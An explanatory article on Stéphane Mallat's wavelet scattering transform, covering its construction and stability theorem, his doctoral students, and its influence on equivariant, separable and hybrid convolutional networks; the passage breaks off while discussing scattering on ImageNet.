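# Stéphane Mallat's students, the Kymatio library and the influence of the scattering transform

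## What is the scattering transform, and who developed it with Mallat?

The scattering transform is a fixed procedure that turns a signal, such as a sound recording or a photograph, into a set of numbers that a computer can compare with those of other signals. It filters the signal with wavelets (short oscillating waveforms, each of which responds to structure at one scale and, in images, one orientation), takes the absolute value of the result, and averages that over a neighbourhood. A second round of filtering, before the averaging, picks up detail that the average would otherwise erase. The procedure is similar to a convolutional neural network, the kind of program that made computers good at recognising images, except that none of its filters are learned from examples. Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician now at the Collège de France in Paris, introduced the transform around 2010 and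 developed it with a succession of doctoral students.

Mallat was first known for his work on wavelets, particularly a fast algorithm behind the JPEG 2000 image format. In CNRS News' profile *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025), he dates his change of subject to 2008, when he came across the results of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. The networks worked very well on new images, and Mallat wanted to know why. He also noticed that their first layers compute something close to a wavelet transform, as do the early stages of the visual cortex and the cochlea. In the abstract of an early lecture, *Recursive Interferometric Representations*, he already presents the new construction as a framework for understanding and simplifying deep networks. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) seek to explain why a network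 should have several layers, how many it should have, and how to choose its filters and non-linear steps, which engineers mostly settled by trial and error.

Convolution means sliding a small filter across a signal and recording the response at every position. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel, and the next layer filters those channels. In an ordinary network, the filter values are learned during training. Some layers use 1×1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each position with learned weights and do no spatial filtering.

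Because the same filter passes over every position, moving the image moves the map of responses by the same amount. This is called equivariance, meaning that the output changes in a way that matches the change in the input. A classifier's final output should usually be invariant, meaning that it stays the same, since a cat on the left of a photograph is still a cat. Two people write the same digit differently, so small deformations should produce only small changes in the output. Bruna and Mallat point out that the output should not be fully invariant to deformation, because enough bending turns a one into a seven.

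### Why the Fourier transform is not enough

The obvious invariant is the modulus of the Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of sine waves that never end. Shifting the signal changes only the phases of those waves, so their amplitudes (the modulus) stay the same. But the modulus works poorly as an invariant when the signal is stretched.

A 1,000 Hz tone that lasts about half a second has a spectral line roughly 2 Hz wide. Stretching the tone by 1% moves the line down 10 Hz, to 990 Hz. That shift is five times the line's width, so the old and new spectra no longer overlap, and the distance between them is about as large as for two unrelated tones. Even half that stretch moves the line by 5 Hz, which is still enough to prevent overlap. The problem is worse for a musical note, because its higher harmonics move further while their lines stay just as narrow. If the harmonics sit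 at multiples of 100 Hz, the first moves by 1 Hz and the thirtieth by 30 Hz.

*Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) states the general case. The change in the Fourier modulus grows with the amount of stretch multiplied by the frequency, and the frequency can be arbitrarily high. So no constant $C$ can guarantee that the change stays below $C$ times the size of the deformation. Mathematicians call this guarantee Lipschitz continuity, and it is the precise meaning of "deformation stability" in this literature. The Fourier modulus also discards too much information. For example, a single click and a steadily rising chirp have the same flat modulus.

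A wavelet avoids the first problem by being less precise. Its frequency band widens in proportion to its centre frequency. With $Q$ wavelets per octave, a wavelet centred at $\lambda$ has a band about $\lambda/Q$ wide, so at 1,000 Hz and four wavelets per octave the band is about 250 Hz wide. A tone that slips by 10 Hz, or 1%, stays well inside the band, and the wavelet's response barely changes. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, put the relative error at the order of the stretch times $Q$, here about 4%. They use eight wavelets per octave for sound, which narrows the band to 125 Hz. This gives finer frequency resolution but roughly doubles the error.

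Speech engineers had long before developed a similar representation, the mel-frequency spectrogram, which averages the spectrum over bands that widen with frequency. Andén and Mallat show that this nearly equals averaging squared wavelet responses over time. The 
averaging makes the representation stable but removes detail. With windows longer than about 25 milliseconds, too much is lost, including a note's attack and vibrato. The scattering transform is an attempt to average over longer windows while keeping that information.

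### Building the transform step by step

Write $x$ for the signal, $\star$ for convolution and $\phi$ for a smooth averaging window. The width of the window is the averaging scale, $2^J$. The zeroth-order coefficient is just a local average:

$$S_0 = x \star \phi$$

Shifting a signal by much less than the averaging window barely changes its local average. But averaging removes detail finer than the window, and it leaves almost nothing of a sound, since audio signals have little energy at the low frequencies that remain.

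Wavelets capture the missing detail. Filtering with a first wavelet $\psi_1$ gives $x \star \psi_1$, which is equivariant to shifts but not invariant. Averaging it directly would give a value near zero, because the wavelet's positive and negative swings cancel. Mallat shows that any linear, shift-invariant operation on the wavelet responses gives zero, so a non-linear step has to come before the averaging.

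He finds that step by elimination. It should commute with deformations, so that warping before or after it makes no difference, which (with a mild smoothness condition) forces it to act on each point separately. It should also preserve the size of the signal and never amplify a difference between two signals. The modulus satisfies all of this, and it is essentially the only choice, up to a constant phase. The first-order coefficients are therefore

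$$S_1 = |x \star \psi_1| \star \phi$$

The wavelets are complex-valued, so taking the modulus removes the fast oscillation and leaves its envelope, a slower curve that traces how strong the response is at each moment. This moves information from high frequencies to low ones, where an average can retain some of it. The construction is equivariant until the averaging makes it invariant.

Taking the modulus throws away the phase, which sounds like a heavy loss. Waldspurger (2015) devoted a doctoral thesis under Mallat to the modulus of the wavelet transform, and for suitable wavelets the loss turns out to be recoverable: the overlapping filters hold enough redundant information to reconstruct the signal. The real loss comes from the averaging, which flattens the envelope. So the transform filters the envelope with a second wavelet $\psi_2$, takes the modulus again and only then averages:

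$$S_2 = ||x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2| \star \phi$$

For example, tones at 1,000 and 1,010 Hz both fall inside the band of one first wavelet, which is more than 100 Hz wide and cannot separate them. Their sum beats ten times a second, and the modulus exposes this beat as a 10 Hz ripple in the envelope. Averaging over 370 milliseconds smooths the ripple away, so $S_1$ holds only the combined strength of the tones. A second wavelet tuned near 10 Hz responds to the ripple, and $S_2$ holds the strength of that response, which indicates the 10 Hz spacing between the tones.

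A sequence of wavelets is called a path, and the number of wavelets in it is its order. Repeating the procedure gives coefficients of higher order, which recover part of what the previous average lost. Since an envelope varies more slowly than the oscillation it came from, only paths that move to lower frequencies carry much energy, and software can skip the rest. For an image with six wavelet orientations and $J = 3$, this leaves one coefficient of order zero, 18 of order one and 108 of order two around each sampled position, and these positions can be eight pixels apart.

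The number of orders worth computing depends on the averaging scale. Andén and Mallat measured how the energy of recorded speech in the TIMIT collection is divided among the orders. With a 23-millisecond window, the first order captures 94.5% of the energy and the second 4.8%. With a 370-millisecond window, the first captures 34.9%, the second 53.3% and the third 11.6%. The energy falls off faster in photographs. Bruna and Mallat found 8.9% in the second order and 0.61% in the third for the Caltech-101 image collection, using a 32-pixel window. Most applications stop at order two for this reason. Stopping there is a better approximation for images than for long stretches of sound, where the third order carries about a quarter of the energy with a 1.5-second window.

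Energy is only a proxy for useful information, which two other experiments test more directly. Andén and Mallat rebuilt recordings from their scattering coefficients. With windows longer than 100 milliseconds, first-order coefficients alone gave crude results. Adding the second order restored attacks and vibrato, though reconstructions became crude again with windows of about 500 milliseconds or more. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with random noise constructed to have the same power spectrum. First-order coefficients could not separate the two, but second-order coefficients placed them at a distance five times the natural variation of the noise.

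The first order alone was not new. For sound, it approximates the mel-frequency spectrogram, and for images it is close to SIFT, a hand-designed summary of local edge directions that was standard in computer vision at the time. Mallat added the cascade and a proof about it.

### The stability theorem

Mallat's paper circulated in 2011, and *Communications in Pure and Applied Mathematics* published it in October 2012. Its main theorem concerns a warped signal $x_\tau(u) = x(u - \tau(u))$, where $\tau(u)$ is the displacement at position $u$. For paths of fewer than $m$ wavelets, there is a constant $C$ such that

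$$\|S_J x_\tau - S_J x\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty + \|\nabla\tau\|_\infty \max\left(1, \log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty}\right) + \|H\tau\|_\infty\right)$$

The left side is the distance between the coefficients of the warped signal and those of the original. On the right:

- $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement divided by the averaging scale. It is the price of moving things. Shift an image by 4 pixels with a 32-pixel window and this term is 0.125; double the window and it halves.
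- $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest rate at which the displacement changes from point to point, in other words the local stretching. It is zero for a pure shift and 0.01 for a 1% enlargement.
- The logarithm compares $\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty$, the largest difference in displacement between any two points, with the stretching. It grows slowly, and for signals of a fixed, limited extent Mallat absorbs it into the constant.
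- $\|H\tau\|_\infty$ measures how sharply the stretching itself varies. For smooth warps it is negligible.

The expression in the bracket does not depend on the signal's frequency. In the Fourier modulus, by contrast, a 1% stretch shifts a note by an amount that grows without limit as the note gets higher.

The proof splits the change into two parts. The first is the effect of displacing an output that the window has already smoothed, which is small only if the displacement is small relative to the window. The second is the difference between warping a signal before the wavelet transform and warping it afterwards. The modulus adds nothing to this difference because it commutes exactly with warping. The hard part is therefore to bound the difference for the wavelets alone, which is possible because they are smooth and localised.

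Mallat also proved that the coefficients, taken over all paths, have exactly the same total energy as the signal. This excludes useless representations that would easily satisfy a bound of this kind, such as one that outputs zero for every signal. The transform also never increases the distance between two signals, so adding a little noise changes the output no more than it changes the signal.

The theorem requires the displacement to be twice differentiable with a gradient of at most one half, which covers stretching and bending but excludes folds, tears and one object passing in front of another. The wavelets must also meet an exact energy condition. Mallat verified the requirements numerically for a cubic-spline wavelet in one dimension, but Bruna and Mallat's image classification used Morlet wavelets (a sine wave under a bell curve), which satisfy the energy condition only to within 25%.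 This seems to matter little in practice. In audio experiments with Morlet wavelets, Andén and Mallat estimated the constant at about twice the largest number of wavelets per octave. The version of the theorem for all orders at once also requires a certain sum over the layers to be finite, and Mallat does not say which signals satisfy this. The version above avoids that condition by limiting the order and including the factor $m$.

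The theorem's largest restriction is that it concerns fixed wavelets, and training can produce filters that break its conditions. Andén and Mallat acknowledged that a designer can build in which variations to ignore when they are known, such as shifts and small warps, but that a network has to learn them from examples when they are unknown or much more complicated. They described the two approaches as complementary.

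### The people around Mallat

Mallat has supervised more than 20 doctoral theses, according to *Between mathematics and computer science* (2025), the announcement of his Gold Medal from CNRS, the French national research organisation. Most of the early ones concerned wavelets and compression. The table lists the people most closely associated with scattering. The thesis years up to 2018 come from Mallat's CV, and the posts come from the alumni list on the *Team* page of the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where his group works.

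| Person | Thesis | Contribution | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Bruna | 2012 | Scattering for images and textures | Professor, New York University |
| Joakim Andén | 2013 | Scattering for sound | Associate professor, KTH, Stockholm |
| Laurent Sifre | 2014 | Scattering over position and rotation together | Research scientist, H Company |
| Irène Waldspurger | 2015 | Recovering signals from the wavelet modulus | CNRS researcher, CEREMADE |
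| Vincent Lostanlen | 2016 | Joint time-frequency scattering, with second wavelets across time and pitch | CNRS researcher, LS2N |
| Edouard Oyallon | 2017 | Hybrid networks: fixed scattering first, learned layers after | CNRS researcher, MLIA |
| Mathieu Andreux | 2018 | First-named author of the paper on Kymatio, the group's open-source library | Researcher, H Company |
| Florentin Guth | 2023 | How trained networks discard phase; statistics of their weights | Faculty fellow, New York University |
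| John Zarka | No public listing | Sparse dictionaries learned on top of scattering | No public listing |

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Stephane Georges Mallat* gives 2013 for Bruna's doctorate, but the thesis, Bruna Estrach's *Scattering Representations for Recognition* (2012), has a submission date of November 2012. The later year may be when the degree was awarded. The title page of Guth's thesis, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), names Mallat as director and gives a defence date of 29 August 2023. Guth holds a research fellowship at the Flatiron Institute in New York.

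It is less clear whether Zarka wrote a thesis with Mallat. ML Anthology's page *Zarka, John* lists four papers with Mallat between 2020 and 2022, and the yearbook of the Collège de France (2023) names Zarka among those who ran Mallat's data competitions at ENS. Neither the ENS alumni list nor the Genealogy Project includes Zarka, but this is only weak evidence against a thesis, since the Genealogy Project also omits Andén, Sifre, Lostanlen and Guth.

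Mallat also worked with collaborators who were not his doctoral students. *High Dimensional Learning*, a set of slides by Bruna, Hirn and colleagues (2014), lists Matthew Hirn and Nicolas Poilvert alongside the students. Hirn and Poilvert worked with Mallat on predicting the energies of molecules from scattering coefficients. Emmanuel Bacry and Jean-François Muzy joined Bruna and Mallat in applying the transform to signals that fluctuate in bursts.

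Mallat told CNRS News that his students and collaborators had "Each, in their own way, [...] brought fundamental contributions." His book *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle* ("Mathematics of the Not So Artificial Intelligence"), published on 10 September 2026, combines a history of the ideas behind AI with an account of his own research. Its publisher, CNRS Editions, describes major advances as collective work across disciplines and generations.

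CNRS News makes a much bigger claim, that Mallat "laid the mathematical foundations for deep learning models". The magazine belongs to the organisation that awarded him the medal, and in the same profile Mallat says that scientists still understand the deep layers poorly. The 2012 theorem does not establish the claim either, because it describes an untrained network. The claim would hold only if trained networks worked largely as scattering does, or if the theory extended to learned filters.

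## How did scattering shape the theory of invariance and equivariance?

Mallat's theorem covers only fixed wavelets. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015) made the first general attempt to prove a similar result for learned filters, in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*. They allow almost any filters, provided that no layer amplifies the signal's energy. The non-linear step can be the modulus, the rectified linear unit (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) or another function that does not stretch distances too much. They also allow pooling by averaging or by skipping positions, which shrinks each map of responses, but not max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. They credit Mallat with pioneering this kind of analysis and present their results as a complement to his.

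Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove that depth can make a network's output increasingly invariant to shifts, whereas Mallat's transform gets this invariance from its averaging window. If pooling in layer $k$ shrinks the maps by a factor $S_k$, then shifting the input by $t$ changes the output of layer $n$ by at most a constant times $|t|/(S_1 \cdots S_n)$. Five layers that each halve their maps therefore divide this bound by 32. Without pooling, the features shift with the image at any depth.

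Their result on deformations is much weaker than Mallat's. For a signal $x$ with no frequencies above $R$, the output changes by at most $C R \|\tau\|_\infty \|x\|$, which depends on how far points move and not on how much the signal stretches. If a half-second tone at 1,000 Hz is stretched by 1%, the end of the wave moves by 5 milliseconds, or five full periods, so $R\|\tau\|_\infty = 5$. Two signals of size one are at most 2 apart, so the bound is useless here unless $C$ is small. The corresponding term in Mallat's bound is 0.01.

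The proof uses only the fact that the network never increases distances, and Wiatowski and Bölcskei note that the bound holds for any mapping with this property. The Fourier modulus, the standard example of an unstable representation, is one such mapping, so the theorem applies equally to it. The theorem is more general because it no longer relies on the property that made wavelets special.

### A stability bound for learned networks

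Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, kept that property. They use a kernel method, which compares inputs through a fixed and often infinite list of features. Their list, $\Phi(x)$, is built in layers from small image patches, and it is rich enough that a whole class of convolutional networks can be written as linear functions of it. For any network $f$ in this class,

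$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\| \, \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|$$

Training affects only the norm $\|f\|$, a measure of the network's complexity. The other factor is the same for every network with that architecture. When $x'$ is a warped copy of $x$, they bound this factor, divided by $\|x\|$, for a network of $n$ layers by

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_n}\|\tau\|_\infty + (n+1)\,C_1\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the width of the last pooling step. This has the same form as Mallat's bound, with the pooling width in place of the averaging scale.

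The bound also gives a reason to prefer small filters. For images, $C_1$ grows with the cube of the patch width (relative to the resolution of the layer below), while larger patches reduce the number of layers needed only logarithmically. Even with fewer layers, going from a width of 3 to a width of 5 makes the stretching term roughly three times larger. This fits the common practice of stacking many 3×3 filters, although that practice predates the theorem.

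Bietti and Mairal's bound slowly worsens as the input's resolution increases, whereas Mallat's holds at all frequencies at once. Bietti and Mairal doubt that a much better result is possible without assumptions about the filters, because training could produce a first layer containing a long, high-frequency sine wave, which would make the network unstable for the same reason as the Fourier transform. The kernel argument requires smooth non-linear steps, so for ReLU networks they use a cruder measure, the product of the largest amplification in each layer. They also acknowledge that $\|f\|$ is hard to control in an ordinary network.

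Bietti and Mairal's work is probably the closest theoretical descendant of scattering. They name Mallat's work as a major inspiration and take their definition of stability and several proof techniques from it.

### Two results from 2026

Mallat's proof that scattering preserves a signal's energy required a technical condition on the wavelets. According to Getter (2026), in *Universal Admissibility for Scattering Transforms*, nobody had rigorously verified that condition for any wavelet in two or more dimensions, including every wavelet used on images. Other mathematicians had found alternative conditions for particular families of filters. Getter proves that scattering preserves energy whenever the filters in each layer together conserve energy exactly and the averaging filter does not block a constant signal, so almost none of the earlier conditions are necessary.

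The argument relies on the modulus, whose output is never negative. It has no positive and negative swings to cancel, so the averaging filter always captures some of it. If a fixed amount of energy survived into ever deeper layers, the filter would capture at least a minimum amount at each layer, and the total captured would eventually exceed the energy of the original signal. Getter also shows that the decay can be slow. For reasonably smooth images, the remaining energy is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as one over the number of layers, and no exponential rate holds for all filters. Measured decay in photographs is much faster than this guarantee.

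In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) study how many images the features can tell apart. There are $2^N$ ways to sort $N$ images into two classes. The separation capacity is the largest $N$ for which a flat boundary in the space of features can produce at least half of these sortings, for almost any choice of images. It is at most twice the number of features, so the 127 coefficients at one image position have a capacity of no more than 254 images. The capacity depends mainly on how the filters' frequency ranges interact with the non-linear step, and pooling generally lowers it. Wiatowski and Bölcskei had shown that pooling makes the deeper features of their networks invariant, so there is a trade-off between invariance and capacity. However, capacity measures the ability to fit arbitrary labels, which a network does not need in order to recognise cats.

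### Rotations: fixed and learned filters

Making a representation invariant to shifts and then to rotations is simple, but it discards too much information, as Sifre and Mallat (2014) explain in *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification*. The same problem arises in an easier case, where a representation is made invariant to horizontal shifts in each row of an image and then to vertical shifts. The result also stays the same when every row shifts by a different amount, which can scramble the picture completely.

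The same thing happens with angles. Suppose a texture consists of a grid of vertical bars and an aligned grid of horizontal bars. If only the horizontal bars shift by half a grid step, the texture looks quite different. But a program that makes each orientation shift-invariant separately computes the same numbers for both versions, because it discards the position of the horizontal bars relative to the vertical ones.

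Sifre and Mallat therefore treat the first layer's responses as a function $\tilde{x}(v, \theta)$ of position and angle together. Rotating the image moves the positions and shifts the angles by the same rotation. The second layer filters over both, using a spatial wavelet $y$ and an angular wavelet $\bar{y}$:

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \left[\int \tilde{x}(v',\theta')\, y\big(r_{-\theta'}(v-v')\big)\,dv'\right] \bar{y}(\theta-\theta')\,d\theta'$$

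The inner integral filters each orientation's map in space, with the wavelet turned by $r_{-\theta'}$ to match that orientation. The outer integral filters across angles. Averaging over position and angle comes only after this, so the relative placement of the bars survives. Sifre and Mallat cite earlier researchers who processed position and orientation jointly to remove noise from images. Their own additions were the scattering cascade and its use for classification.

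Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, use the same kind of convolution but learn the filters. Their first layer applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and later filters extend over both position and orientation. Turning the image by 90 degrees rotates and permutes the maps in a predictable way. These rotations are exact on a pixel grid, and because the four orientations share one filter, the network doesn't have to learn four copies.

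On a standard set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, the equivariant network of 2016 had an error of 2.28%. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) lists an error of 5.03% for a conventional network, or 3.50% when trained on additional transformed images. Later networks of both kinds did better. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) reports 2.87% for a conventional network and 0.80% for one with 12 built-in rotations. The improved conventional network came fairly close to the 2016 equivariant network, so some of the original gap reflected a weak baseline, but building in rotations still cut the error by more than two thirds.

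Cohen and Welling cite scattering, including Sifre and Mallat's extension to rotations, as related work, but their own derivation starts from the mathematics of symmetry groups. Their work appears to have developed in parallel with scattering, which it acknowledges as a precedent, rather than directly from it.

### Did scattering lead to depthwise separable convolutions?

There is a more direct line from Sifre's work to everyday engineering. An ordinary convolutional layer filters in space and mixes channels in a single step. A depthwise separable convolution splits this in two: it applies one small spatial filter to each channel, then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. For a 3×3 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, ignoring bias terms, the weights are:

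| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 | 147,456 |
| Depthwise separable | 3 × 3 × 128 + 128 × 128 | 17,536 |

The separable version needs about an eighth as many. François Chollet writes in *Xception* (2016) that Sifre developed the method during an internship at Google Brain in 2013, inspired by his work with Mallat on scattering. Sifre tried it in AlexNet, an image network, and found small gains in accuracy, much faster convergence and a much smaller model. Chollet based the whole Xception architecture on it, and Andrew Howard and colleagues at Google used it in MobileNets, a family of networks for phones.

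The account is plausible because rigid-motion scattering already filters each map in space before combining angles. The learned 1×1 convolution replaces the fixed angular wavelet. Engineers inherited this computationally efficient factorisation without the wavelets or the stability guarantee. Chollet also mentions other researchers who were working on separable convolutions to save computation, so the method might well have appeared without scattering.

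### From images to graphs

Bruna extended the ideas to data without a grid, such as social networks. A graph has nodes and connections but no obvious way to shift a signal, so it is unclear how to define convolution. In *Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2014), Bruna, Zaremba and colleagues, including LeCun, replaced sine waves with the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the connections, and learned filters by weighting each eigenvector. This early form of the graph neural network drew mainly on Fourier analysis and convolutional networks.

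Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2018), in *Diffusion Scattering Transforms on Graphs*, returned to fixed filters. They let a signal spread along the connections, with a matrix $T$ describing one step, and define a wavelet as the difference between two stages of spreading:

$$\psi_j = T^{2^{j-1}} - T^{2^j}$$

For $j = 3$, this compares the signal after four steps with the signal after eight. The transform then alternates wavelets with a non-linear operation and averages over the graph, as scattering does on images.

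A "deformation" is now a change to the graph itself. The distance $d$ between two graphs is the difference between their spreading matrices, after matching up the nodes as well as possible. For coefficients of order $k$, the change in the output is at most

$$\left(\frac{2d}{1-\beta_-}\right)^{1/2} + k\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{\beta_+^2(1+\beta_+^2)}{(1-\beta_+^2)^3}}$$

times the size of the signal. Here $\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue of the spreading process below the trivial one, and $\beta_-$ and $\beta_+$ are the smaller and larger values for the two graphs. A value near one means that signals spread slowly across the graph.

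The bound does not depend directly on the number of nodes, but it is weaker than Mallat's in two ways. For small changes the square root dominates, so making the change four times smaller only halves the bound. The bound also becomes very loose as $\beta$ approaches one: the factor multiplying $k\,d$ is about 0.9 at $\beta = 0.5$, 15 at 0.9 and nearly 500 at 0.99. On large regular graphs $\beta$ can be very close to one, so the theorem guarantees little for a large grid of pixels, the case Mallat started from. Gama and colleagues describe this as an open problem. They also extend the bound to trained graph networks, with a constant that grows with the size of the learned weights, and expect trained networks to outperform scattering when there are enough labelled examples.

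*Covariance Scattering Transforms* (Cavallo, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the diffusion wavelets to tables of correlated measurements. When few labels were available, its untrained features matched or beat trained networks at predicting people's ages from the thickness of the cerebral cortex.

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a book by Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković, connects research on group-equivariant networks with research on scattering. It derives convolutional networks, graph networks and other architectures from two principles. The first is symmetry, which means that layers should be equivariant to the transformations that matter, with an invariant step at the end if the task requires one. The second is scale separation, which means handling local detail first and combining it at progressively coarser scales. The clearest precedent for the first principle is group-equivariant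 networks, which Cohen helped develop, and the clearest precedent for the second is scattering, which Bruna helped develop. The book has been influential as a design guide. For example, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) explicitly follow its blueprint in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* and place scattering within the same field.

### Do trained networks behave this way?

The theory suggests that a good image classifier should be stable to small warps, and that pooling helps provide this stability. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this in *Pooling Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Appropriate Deformation Stability in CNNs* (2018). They trained networks with and without pooling, smoothly warped the input images, and measured how far each layer's response moved relative to the typical distance between different images.

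As expected, pooling made networks more stable before training. But they were more stable than the task required, and training partly undid the effect. Networks without pooling learned a similar pattern of stability across their layers, mainly by making their filters smoother. The result supports part of Mallat's explanation, since the wavelet proof also relies on smooth filters, but it counts against the idea that stability has to be built into the architecture.

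Petrini, Favero and colleagues looked at whether stability predicts accuracy, in *Relative Stability toward Diffeomorphisms Indicates Performance in Deep Nets* (2021). Stability to warps alone turned out to be a poor predictor. They got a much better one by dividing the network's response to a small warp by its response to random noise of the same size:

$$R_f = \frac{\text{mean squared change under a warp}}{\text{mean squared change under noise}}$$

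This ratio is about one before training and falls by orders of magnitude in the best networks, which become much less sensitive to warps than to other changes. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%. This correlation does not establish that lowering the ratio would improve a network. Still, it suggests that Mallat identified the right kind of transformation, but that sensitivity to it should be measured relative to other changes rather than by an absolute bound.

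Stability to warps also does not protect against perturbations chosen to cause an error. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, again including Bruna, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give the wrong label, and found changes too small for people to notice. Other networks often mislabeled these altered images, called "adversarial examples", too.

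"Intriguing properties of neural networks" analyzes AlexNet much as scattering was analyzed, by bounding how much each layer can amplify a difference between two inputs. The bound is 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, and multiplying the bounds for all eight layers gives nearly 800,000. The corresponding figure for the scattering transform is one. A product as large as AlexNet's means that the architecture offers no useful guarantee against adversarial examples, though it does not prove that they exist, because the worst cases in different layers may never coincide. Bietti and Mairal's bound for ReLU networks contains the same kind of product, so it is probably very loose for networks trained in the usual way.

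### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

If a network can learn stability from examples, it may also be able to learn symmetry, particularly when data and computing power are plentiful. Data augmentation, the alternative to building symmetry into the network, adds rotated or otherwise transformed copies of the examples to the training set.

Much of the recent evidence comes from chemistry, where the symmetry is exact because rotating a molecule does not change its energy. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025), Kreiman, Bai and colleagues trained a standard transformer, the architecture behind language models, directly on atomic coordinates. Its errors were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network given the same amount of training computation. By contrast, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural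 Force Fields* (2025) that the errors of equivariant networks fell faster than those of non-equivariant networks as data, model size and computation increased, so the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale.

These findings can be reconciled, because a well-tuned transformer can match one equivariant network at one budget even if equivariant designs have the better trend. The trend is more relevant to the question of scale, but it depends on which architectures the researchers compared, and it may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

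The case for built-in symmetry is stronger when training data are limited. King and colleagues tested a network designed to tolerate small rotations while remaining sensitive to large ones. In synthetic experiments with limited training data, it outperformed ordinary convolutional networks trained with augmentation. They also point out that full invariance can be harmful, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Building in a symmetry that the data lack brings little benefit. On upright digits, the conventional network in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* had an error of 0.91%, compared with 0.89% for the version with 12 built-in rotations.

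## How much of a trained network can scattering replace or explain?

Mallat and his students studied trained networks by fixing as much of the network as they could, learning the rest from examples, and measuring how much accuracy they lost. At first they learned only a classifier on top of the scattering coefficients. Ten years later they were learning roughly half of the layers and kept only the spatial filters fixed.

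### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat trained only the classifier. Their main test was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They computed second-order coefficients with an 8-pixel window and passed them to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates classes by the widest margin. They got 0.43% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.53% for the best convolutional network trained without artificially distorted digits. The difference is ten images, so the two methods were about equally good.

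Scattering had a clearer advantage when examples were scarce. With 300 training digits, a simpler classifier applied to scattering coefficients had an error of 4.7%, against 7.18% for a convolutional network, though the network had caught up by 10,000 examples. The classifier describes each digit class by its average and a flat space containing its most common variations, then assigns a new image to the nearest space. This suits scattering because small deformations move the coefficients along nearly straight lines. If someone slants a 7 slightly, its coefficients stay close to the flat space for sevens.

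On CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials under changing light and viewing angles, the same simple classifier had an error of 0.2%. Its error was 1% when it used the Fourier spectrum instead, and the best earlier method had an error of 1.53%.

These are favourable cases because two images of the same digit or material differ mainly by small deformations, lighting and random variation, all of which the transform or a simple classifier can remove. Two photographs of dogs, by contrast, can differ in breed, pose and background.

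### Photographs of objects

Oyallon and Mallat tested roto-translation scattering on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014). Like Sifre and Mallat, they filtered over position and orientation together, but they did not make the output fully invariant to rotation, because objects in photographs are usually upright. They used the training data to select about 2,000 coefficients and to train an SVM on them.

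First-order coefficients alone gave an error of 27.4%. Adding the second order reduced it to 19.7%, and the orientation filters and feature selection brought it to 17.7%. A convolutional network trained with labels had an error of 8.2%. The gap was wider on Caltech-256, a set with 256 kinds of object, where scattering had an error of 56.4% and the network 29.4%. However, that network had learned its features from a much larger collection.

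Scattering did about as well on CIFAR-10 as features learned without labels, which had errors between 16.9% and 17.8%. Unsupervised learning at that time apparently added little to what geometry already provided, while training with labels added something more. Oyallon and Mallat suspected that this addition involved relationships between colours and between scales, which their transform kept separate. They noted that the hard part is finding out which transformations matter, since building a scattering transform for a known group of transformations is not difficult.

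*Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2017) projects strong responses back into pixels to find the missing features. Second-order coefficients responded to rippled edges and checkerboards, while the second layer of VGG, a widely used trained network, also responded to corners, crosses and curves. Cotter and Kingsbury proposed that this difference explains the gap in accuracy and designed new filters that respond to such shapes, but they left the classification tests for later work. The comparison still shows that a scattering transform and a trained network of similar depth compute different things after the first layer.

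### Hybrid networks

The next step was to keep scattering for the early layers and learn the later ones. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) moved to ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their first network divides each image into a 14×14 grid and describes each 16×16-pixel square with 1,251 scattering coefficients. Three learned 1×1 convolutions then process each square separately, and only the last three layers combine information from different squares.

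Its top-1 error, the share of images for which the first guess is wrong, was 43.0%, compared with 43.1% for AlexNet, the trained network that had started the deep learning boom in 2012. A network therefore doesn't need AlexNet's learned spatial filters, or most of its mixing of information across the image, to reach the same accuracy.

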